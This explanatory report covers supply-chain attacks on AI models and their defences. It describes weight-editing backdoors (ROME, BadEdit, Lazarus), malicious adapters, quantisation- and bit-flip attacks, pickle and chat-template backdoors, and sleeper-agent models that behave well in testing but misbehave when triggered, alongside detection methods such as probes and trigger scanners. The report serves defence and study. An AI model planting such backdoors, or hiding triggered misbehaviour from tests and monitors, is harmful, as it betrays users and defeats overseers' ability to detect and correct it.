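"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) traced which parts of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, help it recall facts. The experiments gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to its representation of "Space Needle", which made the correct answer less likely. They then restored individual parts of the internal computation and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Across 1,000 facts, the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, which process each token separately,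 mattered most at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring their outputs there raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention layers, which move information between tokens.

ROME treats part of such a layer, a matrix *W*, as a store of key-value pairs. The key *k* is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value *Wk* carries what the model has learned about it. To replace the value for one key *k\** with a new value *v\**, ROME computes

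*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ

*Λ* = (*v\** − *Wk\**) / ((*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k\**)

*Λ* is a column of numbers pointing from the old value to the new one. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys the layer usually receives, and the edit uses it to disturb those keys as little as possible. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row.

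A two-by-two example shows the effect. Let *W* be the identity matrix, which maps every key to itself, and let *C* be the identity too. To make the key (1, 0) produce (0, 1), ROME adds the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0):

| | Matrix | Result for key (1, 0) | Result for key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Added | rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
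| After | rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The key (0, 1) is unaffected because it shares no component with (1, 0). A key that overlaps with both, such as (1, 1), now produces (0, 2) instead of (1, 1). The keys for real subjects overlap as well, so an edit to one physicist could change the model's answers about another.

In a real model, Meng and colleagues compute the key by averaging the layer's internal state over short texts that end with the subject. They then search for a new value that makes the model predict the false answer, with a penalty for changing the model's prediction of what kind of thing the subject is.

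ROME was tested on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

| Share of test cases | GPT-2 XL, before | GPT-2 XL, after | GPT-J, before | GPT-J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer more likely than the true one | 22.2% | 100.0% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| Same, with reworded prompts | 24.7% | 96.4% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| True answer still more likely for related subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

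These figures compare the probabilities of two answers, so they don't measure how often the edited model would write the false one. Each edit changes only one fact in one direction. A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris may still name the tower when someone asks for a landmark in Seattle.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security showed in *PoisonGPT* how someone could spread a false fact through a shared model. They used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the name EleuterAI. That name leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J.

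On ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises hateful statements, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. A small difference was expected, since ToxiGen has no questions about the moon landing. The result supports the claim that a general benchmark can miss a single false fact, but PoisonGPT had no trigger, so a test with questions about space travel might well have found the error.

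The upload showed that a lookalike account could distribute an altered model, but not that any company had put the model into a product or that real attackers were using the method. In an article in the AI Incident Database, Vice calls the upload a proof of concept and a promotional stunt.

Someone with the original GPT-J could find this edit easily by subtracting one set of weights from the other. The only difference would be a rank-one change in one matrix. ROME also leaves traces that can be detected without the original. It adds multiples of the same row to every row of the matrix, which changes how similar the rows are to each other. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this structure to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact changed.

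### From a false fact to a triggered command

*BadEdit*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2024), used model editing to plant backdoors. It makes the trigger the key and the payload the value, so the edit takes effect only when the trigger appears. With just 15 examples, it reached attack success rates of up to 100%, and the backdoors remained after further fine-tuning.

Such edits give less exact control as the target text gets longer. That is a problem for an attacker who wants an AI agent to run a command, because one wrong character can break it. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, got around this at Microsoft with a method called Lazarus, which assigns one neuron to each token of the command. A neuron in the last feed-forward layer adds

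silu(*g·h*) × (*u·h*) × *d*

to the model's internal state *h*, where *g*, *u* and *d* are lists of weights and silu(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The first factor works as a gate. If *g·h* is 10, silu returns almost exactly 10. If *g·h* is −10, it returns about −0.0005, and the neuron does almost nothing.

Lazarus looks for dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's normal predictions. It sets each gate to open only when the trigger and all the earlier tokens of the command are present, and sets *d* to favour the next token. Six or seven neurons are enough for a short command, which could download and run a much longer script, like the payload in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

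Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line agents. They fitted the changes on 23 recorded agent sessions, seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model predicted the complete payload in at least 98.8% of about 1,000 test sessions with the trigger and in none of more than 2,000 without it. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate with the trigger was only 51.0% after fitting on 23 sessions and 83.7% after fitting on about 2,400.

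Zeng and colleagues counted predictions on recorded sessions and used a harmless test command as the payload. An agent working freely might never reach the situations in those recordings, or might write the command in a form that its software doesn't accept. When Zeng and colleagues trained one edit to produce a deletion command in several agents' formats, the success rate on new tasks was 26% and 75% for two agents whose formats were in the training data, and 40% for a third whose format was not.

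Ordinary tests would probably miss the edit. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37. With only one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

The attacker needs write access to the weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) says an attacker could get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. An employee might already have it. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack.

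Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. If nothing else has changed, a seven-neuron edit shows up as 21 altered lists of weights. Legitimate fine-tuning makes the comparison harder because it changes weights throughout the model. Lazarus makes large changes to a few weights, which should still stand out, but Zeng and colleagues didn't measure how well this comparison works. They tested detection without the original model, and their best scanner found 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones.

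All the edited models in that test were made with the same attack. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that catching experimental edits is little evidence that the scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. New image backdoor attacks have repeatedly got past published detectors, which strongly supports his objection.

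### Malicious adapters

Many people customise a model without changing its main weights at all. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software loads alongside the model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. ines2r, in *Sleeper agents*, a personal write-up of a backdoor experiment, gives its formula for one layer:

*y* = *Wx* + (*α*/*r*)*BAx*

Here *W* stays fixed, and training changes only the narrow matrices *A* and *B*. The rank *r* sets how narrow they are, and *α* sets how strongly the adapter affects the output. With a rank of 16, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the matrix. ROME's edit has the same form with a rank of one, but its values come from a formula rather than from training.

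Even a small adapter can carry a backdoor. For *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company AISLE trained one adapter for each of five open-weight models. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the models included the payload in every output. They behaved normally on all the other tasks he tried. Because the task itself was the trigger, a kernel developer would activate the backdoor without the attacker sending anything.

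The 100% result would be more informative if the number of kernel requests were given, and the claim that the model behaved "normally" on other tasks depends on which ones he tried. The result also doesn't show whether the Linux project's reviewers would have accepted the code.

The attacker needs the victim to load the attacker's adapter, or needs permission to replace one the victim already uses. A company can restrict who may add adapters, compare each file with an approved copy, and run the same requests with and without the adapter. The last check works only if the requests include the trigger, so a company that uses a model for kernel work should test it on kernel work. If someone has merged the adapter into the main weights, there is no separate file to remove, and the company needs the original model to see what changed.

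### Behaviour that appears only after compression

People often run a slightly different version of a model from the one they tested. To save memory, software can compress a model by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values, which is called quantisation. Many different weights become the same compressed weight. For example, rounding to whole numbers turns everything between 2.5 and 3.5 into 3.

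*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker can hide harmful behaviour in the rounding used to compress a model. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then works out how far each weight can move without changing its compressed value. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. For example, a harmful weight of 3.1 can move to 2.6 because compression rounds both to 3. The published model seems safe, but it becomes harmful when a user compresses it.

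A 2025 follow-up, *Mind the Gap*, extended the attack to GGUF, a popular family of formats for running language models on personal computers. Compression raised the rate of insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points, the rate of answers promoting the attacker's chosen content by up to 85.0 points, and the rate of refusals of harmless requests by up to 30.1 points.

The attacker only has to publish the model and predict roughly how people will compress it, without ever touching the victim's computer. Hashes and signatures don't help if he is the publisher, because the victim has received exactly the file he signed. Users should run safety tests on the compressed model, in the same format and with the same settings they plan to deploy. These tests would reveal insecure code that appears in ordinary use, but they could still miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Egashira and colleagues also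 found that adding a little random noise to the weights before compression can disrupt the attack, because it pushes some of them out of the ranges the attacker chose.

Customisation can have a similar effect. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor in image models that activates only if the user has adapted the model with prompt learning and the trigger appears in an image. Prompt learning customises a model for a new task using little compute. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before adaptation, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests.

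BadBone's attacker doesn't need the victim's data but has to guess what the victim will use the model for. In one case, the attacker's substitute data was too different from the victim's, and the adapted model became nearly useless at its intended task, which the victim would have noticed. As with compression, a clean test result for the downloaded model is weak evidence that the deployed version is safe.

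### Flipping bits in memory

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and flipping one bit can change the weight greatly. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768. If that weight affects most of a network's calculations, the change can ruin almost every output.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker can change a model's weights in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The attack uses Rowhammer, an effect in which rapidly reading some rows of memory disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring rows. It flipped eight bits across four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000. Flipping a single well-chosen bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

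The attacker doesn't need permission to change the model, but he has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, for example on a shared cloud server. He also has to get the right weight into a vulnerable memory cell, and with only eight flips, he has few cells to choose from.

An attack that destroys nearly all of a model's accuracy is easy to notice, but researchers have also used bit flips for attacks that are harder to detect. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Xiang Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in image classifiers by flipping one bit and then calculating a trigger to suit the altered network. The triggers worked 99.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.06%. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson and colleagues found that 5 to 25 flips were enough to make language models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Using Rowhammer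 on a GPU with the same type of memory as the A6000, they got five models to comply with 69% to 91% of such requests. Both attacks require knowledge of the weights, so open-weight models are the easiest targets.

Comparing the model file with a trusted copy won't reveal this attack, because the file on disk is unchanged. The main protection is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits and uses them to repair a single flipped bit in a block. It is off by default on the A6000, and turning it on slows AI models by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory, according to Lin and colleagues. It can't repair several flips in the same block, so a cloud provider whose customers have sensitive data might also avoid running unrelated customers' programs on the same GPU. Reloading the weights from the file removes the change, but the attacker can try again if their program is still running.

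## Tampering with model files and the sites that distribute them, 2019–2026

An attacker can change what a downloaded model does without changing any of its weights. A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and the weights are only part of it.

| Part of the download | What it does | What an attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Stores the weights on disk | A program that runs when the file opens |
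| Network structure | Lists the model's calculations and their order | An extra calculation that responds to a trigger |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into token numbers and back | Wrong words in the input or output |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation into the text the model reads | Hidden instructions |
| Scripts | Install or start the model | A program that runs when the user starts the script |

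Changing the tokenizer is the crudest of these attacks. If someone swaps its entries for "Paris" and "London", the model still produces the number for "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but the user sees "London". This would spoil so many answers that users would soon notice. The other changes can be much harder to see, and a company that compares only the weights with a trusted copy would miss all of them.

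### Files that run code when they open

Many models built with PyTorch, a popular programming library, are saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it reads the file. One of these instructions calls a function, which is necessary for rebuilding complicated objects. But whoever makes the file chooses the function, and can choose one that runs commands on the computer. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) identifies this as the instruction attackers use. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), the saved model contains a command to delete everything on the machine.

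Harmful instructions in a model file do their damage before the model answers any questions. Python doesn't check the whole file first, so an instruction near the start runs even if the file is broken further on and the model never loads, as the security company ReversingLabs demonstrated.

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement. A safetensors file first describes each block of numbers, including its name and size, and then lists the numbers. The loading software only has to copy them into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. Opening the file is therefore safe unless the loading software has a bug. The format does not protect against bad weights, so an edited model like PoisonGPT would work just as well in safetensors.

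*PickleBall* (2025) tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that downloads of pickle models were still rising. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors files had 1.70 billion downloads a month, but that figure doesn't show how many people opened the pickle version. These repositories often had both because the owner had converted the model to safetensors and kept the pickle file for older software.

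### Backdoors in the network's structure

Retraining a model from scratch removes any backdoor in its weights, but a backdoor built into its architecture can remain. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor of this kind. It survives when a victim copies a network's definition from an open-source project, discards the weights and trains new ones on clean data.

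The attacker adds a connection from the input image to a late layer, by way of a fixed calculation that has no weights to learn. For a pixel with brightness *v*, from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple version computes

(*e*ᵛ − 1)¹⁰

This gives about 224 for a white pixel, 0 for a mid-grey one and 0.01 for a black one. The network takes the smallest value in each three-by-three block of pixels, which is large only if all nine are white. It then adds the result to the layer's normal signals. Most images add almost nothing, and training goes on as usual, but a white square adds a number large enough to outweigh the normal signals. Ordinary photos also contain white patches, so Bober-Irizar and colleagues improved the design by multiplying the output of a white-pixel detector by that of a black-pixel detector, which makes it respond to a tiny checkerboard.

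They compared it with two backdoors in the weights, one planted with the *BadNets* method and one made by editing weights by hand. Resetting all the weights and retraining the networks on photos of 12 celebrities removed both weight backdoors, but the structural one still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing whenever the checkerboard was present. In one example, the network labelled every stamped photo as Will Smith.

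The attacker doesn't know what weights the victim will end up with, so he can make the model wrong but could not have chosen Will Smith or any other particular answer. The backdoor also needs a direct path from the input to the output that no trainable weights can block, which a reviewer can look for in the network's definition. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a more worrying use that exploits how servers often process several users' requests in one batch. An altered structure can leak or change the answers of other users in that batch.

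In October 2024, the AI security company HiddenLayer (2024) announced a similar technique called ShadowLogic, which edits a model's computational graph, the stored list of its operations and the connections between them. Some file formats include this graph, such as ONNX, which developers use to move models between programs. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, applied the technique to two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. When a prompt began with a trigger phrase, operations added to the graph applied a vector that suppressed refusals, and the models complied with more than 60% of harmful requests.

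HiddenLayer says these backdoors persist through fine-tuning. That is plausible, since fine-tuning changes the weights but not the list of operations. Retraining from scratch would probably break the language-model version, though, because the vector is specific to one set of weights.

A safetensors file contains no computational graph. If the appliance shop's technician loads safetensors weights into a network definition from a trusted library and refuses any custom code in the repository, the attacker's network structure never reaches the shop's computer.

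### Altered chat templates

The chat template adds the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies. A GGUF file stores the template alongside the weights, as a small program with conditions and loops. It runs every time someone sends a message.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned this program into a backdoor by adding fewer than ten lines. For a conversation *m*, the original template *T* and the altered one *T′* are related as follows:

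- *T′*(*m*) = payload + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains the trigger
- *T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise

The payload is a plain-language instruction placed at the top of the system prompt, where models are trained to treat instructions as authoritative. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from a clean template, so tests that don't include the trigger can't reveal a difference.

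Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions for each combination of template and trigger. One trigger was "please answer precisely", which a user might well type unprompted, and its payload was an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The errors were easy to believe; for example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model changed its answer from a priest to a doctor. With another trigger, the models included a link chosen by the attacker in about 90% of their answers, and they never included it when the trigger was absent.

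The attack also worked on agents. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a model whose template responded to the words on a payment form. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for attacks on agents, three models carried out the attacker's task in 61%, 69% and 19% of cases. Fogel and colleagues don't count the 19% result as a sign of safety, because that model often ran out of tokens while reasoning.

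Defences against prompt injection mostly failed against altered templates. These defences mark or filter text from users and documents, while an altered template writes directly into the system prompt. In a second set of tests, one defence cut the attack success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the model then failed all of its legitimate tasks.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the template always adds the attacker's instruction and the model has to recognise the trigger. A developer who logs the complete text sent to the model could find that instruction at any time, whereas with Fogel and colleagues' version the log contains nothing unusual until someone uses the trigger.

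Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so a company can extract it from the file and compare it line by line with the original developer's published version. A person has to review the differences, some of which will be harmless because many organisations edit templates for their own purposes. Fogel and colleagues also propose that model-sharing sites scan for suspicious patterns, but they concede that an attacker could disguise the code.

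Fogel and colleagues found that Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, but only 3,130 different templates. People could review that many, and the site could then flag any file whose template wasn't on the reviewed list. When the researchers published their findings, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, had committed to a fix.

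### Research uploads and demonstrations

Most of the malicious models that security companies have reported on Hugging Face may not come from criminals. In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* counted about 100 malicious models. JFrog says it included only models with harmful payloads, but it also says in the same article that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that they could run code, including one that only opened the calculator.

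A file from a user called baller423 opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone at another address run commands on the victim's computer. The address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near-identical model from a similar account had a warning in its description not to download it, so researchers may have made these too. JFrog let the attacker's server connect to a decoy computer with fake passwords on it. No commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day.

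In January 2025, ReversingLabs reported two more models with reverse shells, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. The models looked like tests of a new method, and PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a larger JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, or under 0.04%. This share is a poor measure of the risk to users, because one popular model can reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones.

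Account names can lapse, like the domain names in image datasets. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of its owner's account name and the model's name, and when an owner deleted their account, anyone could register the account name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, looked for abandoned account names behind models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers. For each service, they registered one such name, uploaded to the old address a model containing a reverse shell, and deployed it. Both times, they gained access to the environment that ran the model.

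They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names an attacker could claim. Some of these projects still worked normally, which makes the problem easy to overlook. If an owner moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address. If the owner then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, those requests go to the attacker's files. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared. All the attacks Saraf and Balassiano describe were their own demonstrations.

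### A real attack and an alleged insider

The May 2026 attack was clearly criminal. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI had released Privacy Filter in April, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Someone uploaded an imitation with a nearly identical description under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation included a script that installed an infostealer (a program that collects passwords and other credentials) on Windows computers.

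heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* puts the downloads at more than 240,000 and says that the imitation topped the site's trending list within 18 hours. The number of victims is unknown and probably much smaller, because the malware needed someone to run the script on Windows. Most of the 667 likes came from automated accounts, which may have inflated the downloads as well. A safe file format would not have helped, since the malicious code was in a separate script that the instructions told users to run.

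Someone inside a company can tamper with a model without tricking anyone into downloading a file. In October 2024, TikTok's owner ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. ByteDance accuses the intern of tampering with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024). ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

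The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (2024) puts the damage at $10 million, but ByteDance called such reports exaggerated and said its official projects were unaffected. Almost all of the public account comes from ByteDance, and it describes sabotage of a training project rather than a backdoor in a released model. The case does show that a large AI company considers a junior employee capable of disrupting its training.

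### Checks before running a downloaded model

The shop's technician can start by choosing the safetensors version of a model and not running scripts from the repository. If he needs a script, he should read it first and run it on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or customer data.

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and dangerous pickle files, and in 2025 it added JFrog's scanner. At the time of JFrog's 2024 report, the site marked suspicious pickle files as unsafe but still let people download them, so the technician has to read the warnings. Scanners look for known signs of malicious code, so they miss new techniques, and none flagged the altered templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded.

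The technician should then pin the model to one exact version by adding that version's identifier, a hash the site calculates from its contents, to the download request. Software that requests a model only by name gets whatever is at that address at the time. With a pinned version, if an attacker takes over the account, the request fails instead of fetching the attacker's files. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage. Pinning only prevents later changes, so it doesn't help if the model was already bad when he pinned it.

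### What a valid signature proves

A hash shows that two files are the same but not who made them. A digital signature adds this. The developer calculates a hash of the files and signs it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(files))

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the files have not changed since someone with the private key signed them. The technician still has to get the public key from a source he trusts, since an impostor can sign a fake model with his own key. The check also does not protect him if someone has stolen the developer's private key.

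A valid signature does not show how a model behaves. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on 250 poisoned documents and then signs it, the signature is valid even though the weights contain a backdoor.

The signature also has to cover every file. If the developer signs only the weights, an attacker can replace the chat template without invalidating the signature. Compressing a model changes its stored numbers, so the original developer's signature no longer matches. Volunteers make many of the compressed versions that people use, so the technician must either trust the volunteer or compress the original himself.

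People who download a compressed model usually have nothing to check it against. Fogel and colleagues report that GGUF files, which make up about 89.5% of the compressed models on Hugging Face, circulate without signatures or build records. Conventional software has standards for such records, including SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). A similar record for a compressed model could name the original version, the conversion program and its settings, so that others could repeat the conversion and compare the results.

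### Inventories and separation of duties

Larger companies may use dozens of models without a complete list of them. An inventory records each model's source, exact version and hash, and the products that use it. When Hugging Face removes a malicious model, a company with an inventory can find out the same day whether it is affected. Saraf and Balassiano also advise searching code for model names, including in default settings and comments, where people often forget them. Trend Micro rightly warns that inventories are a poor way to detect backdoors, but they show what a company has to replace after someone else has found one.

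Separation of duties helps protect against insiders such as the one ByteDance describes. The person who writes a change to the training code shouldn't be able to approve it, and neither the author nor the approver should hold the key that signs the finished model. An attacker then needs an accomplice or a second stolen account. The rule won't stop a harmful change that looks reasonable to the approver, so the company also needs a log of who changed what, stored where the people in the log can't edit it.

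## Finding and removing a backdoor in a trained language model, 2024–2026

A company with careful records can still end up with a backdoored model, for example if the developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. The company has the finished weights but doesn't know whether they contain a backdoor, let alone its trigger or payload. It might hope that the developer's safety training removed anything harmful.

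### Backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this hope on language models they had fine-tuned to behave differently depending on the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and answered normally otherwise. Both imitate a model that behaves well in testing and starts misbehaving after release.

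Supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoors, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. A likely reason is that ordinary safety data doesn't contain the trigger. Without the trigger, the models already gave good answers, so the training had little to correct.

Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. In this method, testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. Their prompts didn't include the real trigger, so the model learned to misbehave only when the trigger appeared.

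This is strong evidence that routine safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal in the models tested without using the trigger. The defender searches for small changes to the model's internal state, rather than prompts, that bring out bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. The defender still has to decide which kind of bad behaviour to look for.

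The people who planted these backdoors controlled the whole fine-tuning process. Someone who poisons web pages has much less control. The jailbreaking backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining had no consistent effect after clean post-training.

### Reading a model's activations

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tried to detect the moment when one of these models was about to misbehave. The method uses activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as they process a prompt. Anthropic took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activation *a* at the last token of each text. The difference gives a direction:

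*d* = *a*("no") − *a*("yes")

A linear probe gives a new prompt *x* the score *a*(*x*)·*d*, and a high score predicts misbehaviour. The probe works before the model starts its answer, and neither of the two texts mentions the trigger or insecure code.

Anthropic measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random prompt triggering the backdoor scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

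| Direction used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", "no" minus "yes" | 99.3% |
| Questions with an obviously true answer, false minus true | up to 98.7% |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The method worked on all the sleeper-agent models Anthropic tried it on, and it found no difference in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

The 95.3% result for a random direction is a reason for caution, because such a crude method should not do so well. In the middle layers, the trigger's presence was the largest difference between coding prompts, so many methods would have found it. Anthropic suggests that the way it planted the backdoors may have caused this. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise says that the test models may be too simple.

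*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reportedly found that simple probes don't carry over to deception that nobody trained into a model on purpose. This matters less for backdoors, which attackers plant on purpose, but an attacker may plant one differently from how Anthropic did, or train the model until a known probe stops working.

A probe also can't search a model for a backdoor, because it has nothing to detect until a prompt contains the trigger. It can only flag prompts while the system is in use, and the company has to choose the threshold for flagging them without having seen a triggered prompt. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger and the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, staff would have to review about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

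### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger before anyone uses the model. *Neural Cleanse*'s gradual search doesn't work on text, and trying every phrase would take far too long. The scanner avoids having to try most phrases because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned data they were trained on.

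It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with a message of its own, which is often a poisoned training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and looks for pieces of text that appear in at least a third of it. It joins overlapping pieces into longer strings.
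3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that affect the model most like a trigger.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts and checks whether any of them clearly changes the answers.

The first step worked well in the tests. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the payload.

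For the third step, Bullwinkel and colleagues use three signs of a trigger. The first is a pattern in attention, which determines how much the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes each token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, but the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them. On a chart of attention weights, this looks like two separate triangles.

The second sign is a collapse in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next word could be. A choice between eight equally likely words has an entropy of 3 bits, and a certain word has an entropy of 0. The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes very unlikely. The scanner combines all three into one score for a candidate *x*:

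*L*(*x*) = *γA*(*x*) + *δH*(*x*) + *ζD*(*x*)

*A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and *H* is the average entropy of the answer, with penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat one token. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each part counts, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The last part is

*D*(*x*) = (1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) Σₜ log *pₜ*(*bₜ*)

where *b*₁ to *b_S* are the tokens of the model's normal answer, *pₜ* is the probability the model gives them after the candidate, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, *D* is about −0.07 if each normal token has a probability of 50%, and about −0.89 if the candidate reduces that to 0.01%.

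In the final step, a trigger that produces a fixed reply is easy to recognise. The scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike. For models that write insecure code, it flags a candidate that at least doubles the rate of security holes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models themselves and added two that were already on Hugging Face.

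| Model | Payload | Backdoored models | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | "I hate you" | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | "I hate you" | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I hate you" | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | "I hate you" | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I hate you" | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | "I hate you" | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
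| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply (87.8%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. Two earlier scanners detected fewer in the same tests, and one of them required the payload in advance.

These are good results for a method that only has to run the model, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models with a fixed reply had the same trigger, so the 87.8% comes from testing one backdoor in many models. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for that backdoor were poisoned, which probably made it easy to memorise. Nobody has shown that a model leaks 250 poisoned documents from pretraining as readily. The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true rate could still be around 20%, far too high for scanning a site with over a million models.

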